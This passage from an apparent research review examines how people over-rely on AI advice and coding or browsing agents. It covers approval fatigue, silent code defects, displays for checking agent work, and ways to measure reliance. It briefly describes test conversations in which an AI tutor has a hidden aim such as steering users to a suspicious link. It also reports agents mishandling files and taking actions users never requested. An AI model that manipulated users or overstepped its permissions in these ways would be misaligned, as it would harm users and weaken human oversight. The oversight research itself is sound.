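| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
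| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in the three studies where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, and in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their counts suggest instead that, in the four studies where the AI was better, clinicians lost more by keeping their own wrong diagnoses than they gained by correcting the AI's errors. Clinicians who started with the right diagnosis gave it up for the AI's wrong one only 9% to 15% of the time, but those who started with the wrong diagnosis kept it against correct advice 59% to 84% of the time. People made the same kind of mistake when they overruled an accurate lie detector, as did recruiters who overruled a perfect AI.

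The design may have encouraged this stubbornness, because clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. All four studies also used a simulated AI. Still, they show that a human-AI combination can be less accurate than the AI alone even when there is very little over-reliance. Getting clinicians to accept more correct advice would therefore have improved accuracy more than reducing over-reliance further.

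### Whether anyone can pick out the AI's errors

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could add to a stronger model and how much of that a practical method could capture. They assembled 1,886 questions testing specialist knowledge, fact-finding, understanding of long texts and the ability to spot deceptive behaviour by an AI. For each question, they took GPT-5-mini's most common answer across 20 attempts and the majority vote of several lay participants.

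The researchers dropped one set of 300 factual questions from the main comparison because the AI answered 98.3% of that set's test questions correctly, which left people almost nothing to correct. On 952 test questions from the other sets, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. If someone could have picked out exactly those questions and used the human answers on them, accuracy would have reached about 77.8%.

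The figure is low partly because the AI is more accurate than people and partly because both tend to find the same questions hard. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have been right on about half of the questions the AI got wrong, or 15.5% of all questions.

The researchers tried several rules that used the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the human answer otherwise. The best rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points out of a possible 8.9. That is about four questions in 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. On the questions about deception, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

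Xu and colleagues then tested whether people could find the errors themselves. They took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed a new group of people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 such questions in the test set, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. About two-thirds of the extra correct answers were on questions the AI got right, and the smaller improvement on questions it got wrong could have been due to chance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

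The gap between 77% and 61% shows that people had only a limited ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The 61% figure slightly overstates their over-reliance. About a fifth of that 61% still got the right answer, presumably because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct, so roughly 48% adopted a wrong suggestion.

People were most useful on some of the deception questions. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to open a suspicious link. People and GPT-5-mini were about equally accurate overall, but people detected social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini detected technical threats such as the links. Assigning each kind of case to whichever was better at it could work well, if someone could sort the cases first.

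Splitting up the work badly can also remove the question that people are good at. Xu and colleagues had the AI break each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. The AI turned one conversation about a malicious link into ten questions about gardening, which the tutor had been discussing. It never asked people whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and this method got every deception question in the low-confidence test wrong.

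The participants were not specialists, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's errors. GPT-5-mini was also a small model, well behind the best now available. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so the 8.9% would probably shrink unless the participants were also more skilled.

### Whether more time and research help

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge an AI's answers better when they can question it or look things up. The paper is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

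In the first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned an AI model for as long as they wanted, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on three of every four, and told participants that it was right most of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model.

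Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher (73% versus 69%). Showing both sides may therefore help people catch errors, but in this study it didn't make them more accurate than the model.

The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before they started, and half also received the model's suggestions on what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. After the research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even where it was wrong. Participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern.

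Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. GPT-4 got 25 of every 100 questions wrong, and if these people's mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have answered about 18 of those 25 correctly. Human research could therefore probably have improved accuracy a lot, but people who saw the AI's answer first didn't achieve that gain. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants took any fact that supported part of the AI's reasoning as support for its conclusion. The group of ten was small and not randomly assigned, but its result is a reason to have people do their research before they see the AI's answer.

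These results conflict with a more hopeful 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was larger, at 3.6 against 5.8. This suggests that people did well partly by answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know answers that the model gets wrong, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

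The reanalysis supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people used. The pattern also didn't appear on questions about a long text, where people and the model may have had different reading skills. Recchia and colleagues say only that people's extra knowledge "likely contributed" to the earlier results.

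### What average accuracy leaves out

The main argument for keeping human judgment is that accuracy measures count every mistake equally. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 prescriptions and is right on 98%. A pharmacist overrides it correctly five times and wrongly 30 times, so accuracy falls to 95.5%. If each wrong override leads to a phone call to a doctor and each correct one prevents an overdose, the pharmacy should keep her. Her overrides are worthwhile as long as a correct one does more than six times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

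But if some of the pharmacist's 30 wrong overrides dismiss a genuine warning about an overdose, she may do more harm than she prevents. The pharmacy could let her stop a prescription the AI has approved but require a second opinion before she releases one it has blocked. So the case for human review is strongest where an unnecessary intervention does little harm and is easy to undo.

People may also be better at some groups of cases even when an AI is more accurate on average. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, warn that good overall performance can conceal higher error rates for some groups. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors on 1,000 patients, ten of them on 50 patients with an unusual medical history. It is 98% accurate overall but only 80% accurate for those 50. A doctor who is right 90% of the time would make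 about 100 errors if she decided every case, but only about five on those 50. If she decided those cases and the AI decided the rest, the total would fall from 20 errors to 15.

The doctor needs to know in advance which patients to handle herself, and she may be able to tell from local knowledge. She may know that her clinic treats many people with a condition that was rare in the AI's training data, or that a machine has been giving faulty readings all week. Choosing cases this way is a better use of her judgment than reviewing everything, but it only works while the AI lacks what she knows. If the clinic gives the AI the machine's maintenance log, her advantage may disappear.

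Ferrario and colleagues also point out that reviewing an AI's output takes effort, which most research on complementarity ignores. If a doctor spends three hours a day checking an AI to gain half a percentage point of accuracy, her patients may benefit more from three more hours of appointments. A good arrangement also doesn't have to achieve complementarity. If an AI were perfect, no combination of human and AI could do better than the AI alone, but always deferring to it would be perfectly reliable.

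Accountability is a reason to involve people even when they can't improve the answers. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right. That person doesn't have to approve each diagnosis, because a hospital can be responsible for choosing the AI, monitoring its results and stopping it when they get worse. Where the law requires a person to decide each case, the practical aim is to help that person decide as well as possible, and both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses show that AI usually helps.

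Some decisions also have no correct answer, so an AI cannot be more accurate than people about them. For example, a cancer screening programme has to choose how many healthy people to call back for each additional cancer it finds. An AI can predict the consequences of each choice, but the choice depends on how much weight people give to missed cancers and needless worry. People can make that judgment when they set up the programme and revisit it as results come in, without overriding the AI on individual scans.

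## Whether results about advice apply to AI agents that do the work

In most experiments on over-reliance, people saw an AI's answer and decided what to do with it. Someone who hands work to an agent often has no answer of her own to compare with the result, and she may see a mistake only after it has done harm. Recent studies show that people accept wrong work from agents too, even when they check it. There is much less evidence on what would help them.

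### What changes when the AI acts

In a standard advice experiment, participants answer first, which gives them a reason to question a different answer from the AI. But in about half of the cases in the trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues, teams had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was wrong in about 27% of those cases. The tournament's over-reliance rate of 1.7% leaves out mistakes by teams with no answer, because they had no right answer to give up. People who delegate a job because they can't do it or don't have time usually have no answer of their own either.

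An agent also carries out many steps after a single request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. According to the AI that labelled the sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer who reviews the result is therefore mostly reviewing choices she didn't make.

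An agent's mistake can take effect at once, whereas bad advice has no effect until someone follows it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the agent's request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything the file contains.

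Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions.

### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled what the agent produced at first:

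- On two tasks, the code was correct.
- On two, it had a visible failure. The supplied tests failed, and a comment pointed out the problem.
- On two, it had a silent defect. The code passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The researchers warned them that the supplied tests covered only basic functions. They could not submit code until it passed those tests, so a visible failure was hard to overlook. Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%).

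In one task, the agent had to work out how much each member owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

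| What participants did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these steps. Only six of the 43 failures came from not checking at all. In 23, participants made general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code, and in five they tested for a different problem. In the other nine, they had evidence of the defect but misread it or couldn't repair the code. Telling people what to test would therefore probably help more than telling them to check more often.

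Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. The share who caught the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have been spent repairing it.

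Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People with more experience of using AI agents did no better than the rest.

The 39% figure comes from six defects the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how many errors programmers catch at work. One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, which may have lowered the rate. But the agent made a silent error in a third of the tasks and failed visibly in another third, which gave participants far more reason to be suspicious than a good agent would.

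### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether seeing the agent fail made people more careful afterwards. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9%). A single success may have ended their extra caution.

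The evidence for this is weak because the 11 tasks came from only six people. The paper's overall totals also imply one more fixed defect than these two groups contain. If the extra defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate would be 18%.

Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same set of three tasks, and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison could miss an effect of the failure, because everyone completed two sets in the same order, and half of the "before" tasks came from the second set, when participants had already seen the agent fail in the first.

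Between the two sets, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks exposed the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%. Seeing the errors they had missed may have taught them what to look for, although practice could also explain the improvement. Programmers at work rarely get this kind of feedback so soon, because a silent defect may stay hidden for months.

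### Explanations of an agent's work

Many agents show a record of their steps so people can check them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people affected noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

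In the second study, participants judged whether the answer in an agent's finished work was correct. Several accepted wrong answers because the agent had followed steps that seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

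The third study compared an improved version of the list with the ordinary record. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more right answers. They took about 230 seconds to find errors with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

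The design of the list may explain why it didn't help people catch more errors. It put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if wrongly. It could therefore draw attention to the agent's assumptions but not to mistakes the agent had recorded as successes. In the advice experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance most when they made the AI's errors obvious. The same condition seems to apply to agents, though a study of 12 people could have missed a moderate benefit.

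### Approval fatigue

There is now some evidence of the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

The same article describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

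The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to protect than ordinary users. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who saw the command late may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how fast they worked. The company also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check.

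Other evidence suggests that people do click without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button simply to get rid of requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that agents not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

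Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. But anyone could have seen that these commands were dangerous. People may add more when the danger depends on something only they know, such as which folder holds the only copy of a thesis.

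People also seem to review plans more carefully than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they caught. But the difference suggests that people's attention is better used on a few larger decisions.

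*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two designs that save users' attention. Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Others work in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can act freely. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox protects people only if someone has set its limits correctly.

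### Complacency or a better way to supervise

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

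One interpretation is that these users have become complacent, like the people in the flight simulators.

Anthropic favours another interpretation: experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch how the work turns out. Users who approve each action can correct the agent at the next request, so they rarely need to interrupt it, while users who let it run have to interrupt when they see a problem. If people refuse only 14% of dangerous commands when asked for approval, they also lose little protection when they are no longer asked.

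Results can improve while people intervene less. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

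Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting than other users from the start.

The programming experiment does not support the idea that using agents teaches people to supervise them, since frequent users caught no more silent defects than others. With only 36 participants, it could have missed a modest benefit.

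Both interpretations could be true of the same person. A programmer may be right to stop reading routine commands and still miss a defect that doesn't stop the program from running. The usage data can't show how common this is, because they record approvals and interruptions but not the errors that got through. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to test. A lawyer who judges a contract drafted by an agent by its outcome may not discover a bad clause until there is a dispute.

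### When people choose to let an AI act

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 tasks in a web application, such as writing a post or deleting a user. One group used only the application's pages and forms, and another could also instruct an AI assistant. The researchers gave a third group the same choice but told them to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

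Many students in the third group still did the work themselves. Students in the two groups with an assistant sent it fewer than 0.4 messages per task on average, and differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation. They used it about as often to delete records as to look them up, although deletions are much harder to undo.

The number of messages doesn't show how carefully students worded their instructions or checked the results, and the study didn't measure how many errors they accepted. Its main lesson is that an experiment that tells one group to delegate and another to work by hand may understate the effects of delegation, because some people in the first group won't delegate.

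Gor and colleagues observed the same people using AI in two roles. When the AI only advised, people more often relied on it too little than too much, but when it could answer for the team, they usually muted it too late. The 18% of muting decisions that came too early were further from the ideal time, by almost ten questions on average.

This gives some support to the view that findings depend on the AI's role, since the people and the AI systems were the same in both cases. But the two roles involved different kinds of question, and the researchers measured mistakes differently in each. Their ideal muting time also assumed perfect knowledge of which questions the AI would get wrong. Real teams had to see some failures first, so they were bound to mute it too late sometimes. They still gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have earned.

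### Which advice findings researchers have tested with agents

The table compares four findings from advice research with the evidence on agents.

| Finding about advice | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|
| People accept many wrong outputs | Direct tests with defective code, wrong answers from web research and dangerous commands |
| Explanations often fail to help people tell right from wrong output | One direct comparison of displays, with 12 people |
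| People who answer first follow the AI less | No direct test, but some research on plans and rules made in advance |
| People check less as the AI becomes more accurate | No test that varied an agent's accuracy, only usage data on growing experience |

The first finding also applies to agents, but the rates aren't comparable. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, people gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time. In the programming experiment, programmers failed to fix 61% of silent defects. The higher rate doesn't show that people rely more on agents, because the programmers had no right answer to give up and the defects were hard to find.

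None of these studies asked people to do a whole job themselves before seeing the agent's version. Doing the job first would defeat the purpose of delegating it, but people can still decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

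One group approved or blocked each action as it came up. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. In a third group, an AI reviewed the actions.

People who set rules blocked a share of the unrequested actions that was 20 percentage points lower than the share blocked by people who judged each action. The published counts imply that about 60% of these actions went ahead in the group with rules and about 40% in the other group. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, so the rules settled little in advance. They then approved most of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

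These results don't show that firm rules fail, since few participants set any. Yan also compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the experiment why people with rules approved more.

Helping to plan an agent's work is another way for users to think before they see the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in an agent's planning did not lead to appropriate trust. Grunde-McLaughlin's team leaves it to future research to study techniques that make people think before accepting an AI's answer.

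A closer equivalent of answering first would be to write down a test for the finished work before the agent starts. In the programming task where only one of 12 participants fixed the silent defect, the agent wrongly merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. A test written beforehand, requiring that a class ending at ten and another starting at ten stay separate, would have exposed the defect. None of these studies tried this approach, which would help only people who thought of the right case. Most participants who missed a silent defect had never tested the case that would have exposed it.

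## How to test whether a finding holds for newer AI

Suppose researchers repeat a 2022 experiment on AI advice with a current chatbot, and the share of wrong answers that people accept falls from 60% to 40%. The new model's errors may be easier to see. The participants may have used chatbots for years, unlike those in 2022. The product may now show its sources. Any of these changes could explain the fall, and researchers can't tell which one did just by repeating the experiment. An unchanged result would be just as hard to interpret, since the errors could have become harder to notice while users became more careful.

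*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites earlier research in which both a model's accuracy and people's history with it strongly affected how far they relied on it. The model can also change during an experiment, so that early and late participants use different systems. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) include this among the problems they heard about from 16 experts who had run studies of how AI affects people's performance. One expert complained that people don't distinguish between how well users do with AI now and how well they would do after a few more years of practice.

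### Designs that separate the causes

The most direct way to isolate the model's effect is to randomly assign similar people an old or new model for the same task on the same website. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did this with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who worked either without AI or with one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. The models' own work improved with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of people's work with them stayed about the same, which tests of the models alone would not have shown.

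The main weakness of this design is that participants bring today's habits, so they may respond to an old model differently from people who used it when it was new. Merali's experiment also measured time and quality, not how many AI errors people accepted, and splitting 500 people into 14 equal groups would leave only about 36 in each.

Replaying old prompts through a new model keeps the user's side fixed instead. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator, with at least ten tries each. Some had DALL-E 2 and others had its successor, DALL-E 3, and nobody knew which they had. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which let them split the improvement into two parts:

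**Total gain = gain from running old prompts on the new model + further gain from the prompts people write for the new model**

The model alone accounted for 51% of the gain, and people's changed prompts for the other 49%. A replay alone would have missed about half of the improvement. In another group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, which removed 58% of the gain. The image model was the same, so changing the product around a model can matter almost as much as changing the model.

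Replay also can't measure over-reliance by itself because, as in Potts and Sudhof's study, nobody reads the new answers. Researchers could fix this by giving the replayed answers to new participants to review.

A better model usually makes both fewer errors and different kinds of errors. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to set the error rate and the type of error independently, as Anthis and colleagues did with their diagram tool. They also hid the results of participants' own prompts until the end, so that only the demonstration could affect how much people relied on the tool. However, the errors are artificial, some combinations may match no real model, and even the most accurate version failed 10% of the time.

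A study that follows the same users across an update shows what happens when their experience no longer matches how the AI behaves. It needs a comparison group without the update, because people also improve with practice. Bansal and colleagues had such a comparison in their assembly-line game, but they assigned the correct labels at random so that no player could become an expert at the task, whereas real reviewers often are experts. A company could run a more realistic version by releasing an update to some users first and comparing them with users still on the old version.

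A company running such a test should measure which AI outputs people accept, not only how much they say they trust the AI. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update made it worse.

Long sessions with very rare errors test whether people stay alert when an AI almost never fails. Short sessions can't test this through experience alone, because many people would see no errors whether the AI was 99% or 99.9% accurate. Over 100 decisions, about 37% of people would see no errors with the 99% accurate AI, and about 90% would see none with the 99.9% accurate one. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) points out that most studies follow people for hours or weeks, while real use develops over months or years. The main weakness of long sessions is that they produce very little data on errors for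 the time they take.

### How many decisions a rare error requires

An AI that is 99% accurate makes one error per 100 decisions on average. If people accept about half of the errors, researchers need about 96 errors, and therefore about 9,600 decisions, to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within five points takes about 38,000 decisions.

Comparing two models is harder. Suppose people accept 50% of errors from a 99% accurate AI and 60% from a 99.9% accurate one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 390 errors from each, which means 39,000 decisions with the older AI and 390,000 with the newer one. At a minute per decision, the experiment would take more than 7,000 hours of participants' time. This estimate is too low because it treats every error as independent evidence. Ten errors missed by one careless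 reviewer are weaker evidence about people in general than one error missed by each of ten reviewers.

Planting errors speeds up data collection, but it changes what participants experience. Suppose the AI being studied is 99% accurate. Planting ten errors in 100 otherwise correct outputs produces data ten times as fast, but participants are then using a 90% accurate AI. Planting exactly one keeps the accuracy at 99% and guarantees that every participant sees an error, but it still takes 100 decisions to observe one response to an error.

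Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors at work, which is more practical because people there already review large amounts of AI output. Suppose a company's staff check 10,000 outputs a week from a 99% accurate AI. About 100 are wrong, but nobody knows which. If the company plants another 100 errors, it can estimate within a week how often staff accept wrong outputs, but it doubles the error rate they face. If it plants ten a week, the error rate rises by only a tenth, but the same estimate takes ten weeks. The company would have to remove the planted errors before anyone used the work. It should also copy them from mistakes the AI has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

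### Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance

Even when a test includes enough AI errors, the share of them that people accept is a poor basis for comparing models, because it can rise when people sensibly follow a better AI more often. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. She sees the same case, the participant's first answer, the AI's answer and any explanation. She also knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the likelier one. Her score is the best anyone could expect with that information.

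The researchers then calculate how well she would do if she had to follow the AI as often as the participant did, but could choose the cases in which to follow it. This divides the participant's loss into two parts:

- **Loss from relying too much or too little** = best possible score − best score at the participant's rate of following the AI
- **Loss from failing to tell good advice from bad** = best score at that rate − participant's actual score

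Suppose a tax adviser disagrees with an old AI on 100 yes-or-no questions and later with a new AI on another 100. In each set, half the questions are routine and half are unusual. She follows the old AI on 40 routine questions and 30 unusual ones, and the new AI on 40 of each. Assume that, within each kind of question, whether she follows the AI is unrelated to whether it is right.

| | Old AI | New AI |
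|---|---|---|
| AI right on routine questions | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| AI right on unusual questions | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| AI's errors she accepts | 32 of 50 (64%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| How often she follows the AI | 70% | 80% |
| How often she should follow it | 50% | 100% |
| Best possible score | 80 | 80 |
| Best score at her rate of following | 68 | 76 |
| Her actual score | 56 | 68 |
| Loss from relying too much or too little | 12 | 4 |
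| Loss from failing to tell good advice from bad | 12 | 8 |

The best policy with the old AI is to follow it on every routine question and no unusual ones, which gives 80 right answers. Someone who had to follow it 70 times would do best to follow it on every routine question and 20 unusual ones, and would get 68 right. The adviser gets only 56 right because she also overrides the AI on routine questions where it is probably correct.

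She accepts 80% of the new AI's errors, up from 64% with the old one, so by that measure her reliance has got worse. But the new AI is more likely than she is to be right on both kinds of question, so she should now follow it every time. She has gone from relying on the AI too much to relying on it too little, and her total loss has halved from 24 answers to 12.

Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the largest gain possible from combining the two sets of answers instead of always following whichever party is better overall. With the old AI, the largest possible gain is 30 right answers, so each loss is 40% of it. With the new AI, the largest possible gain is zero, so the division is impossible. Studies of very accurate AI should therefore report the losses as numbers of answers or percentage points.

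The framework can change which remedy looks promising. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers who ran it had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, so a warning to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much.

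The best possible score is hard to estimate when every case is different. If analysts use the known answer to each case, they overestimate the score by assuming that a rational decision-maker would know every answer. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a high estimate that way and a low one by grouping similar cases. Their method also requires participants to answer before they see the AI's advice, so it doesn't fit work that people delegate without attempting it.

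### Platforms that hold the AI's behaviour steady

Commercial chatbots are poorly suited to controlled experiments because their answers vary and their developers update them. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which participants talk to a live model while researchers control its instructions, tone and length of reply. The platform also records how long people take to write a prompt and what they delete. The researchers had not yet collected any study data with it. Controlling the instructions also doesn't stop a provider from updating the model, so an experiment still needs a version that the provider won't change.

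Bansal and colleagues' game gives researchers much tighter control. They can set the AI's accuracy, the pattern of its errors and the penalty for a mistake, and change any of these in any round. However, the AI only labels simple objects.

A more realistic option is to adjust one behaviour of a real language model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, which researchers can download and keep unchanged. It used a steering vector, an adjustment inside the model that makes a chosen behaviour stronger or weaker. One experiment exposed people to the model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also scored 100 released models on the same test prompts to see where real products fell on their scale. A study of over-reliance could use the same approach to vary how confident an AI sounds.

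In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the AI "unscripted but pinned" in tests of how well people work with it, meaning that participants use a live model whose version stays the same. A script would remove the natural errors that people need to handle. Before using a task, Peh and colleagues have the AI attempt it alone many times, and again after any change of model. In about 700 simulated runs, a current model overcame many familiar ways of making a task hard, so an old question chosen because it fooled an AI may no longer produce an error for participants to catch.

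It takes many runs to show that an AI rarely makes mistakes. Even 300 runs without a mistake show only that its error rate on that task is probably below 1%.

### What a paper should report

Many papers leave out details that readers need to judge whether a result still applies. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of those with full text available reported when the tests took place, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) looked closely at 40 papers. Seven identified the exact model version, and three clearly repeated tests on a newer one. Iacono chose the papers for variety, so these counts don't show how common the practices are. Both audits cover AI research broadly, not just studies of over-reliance.

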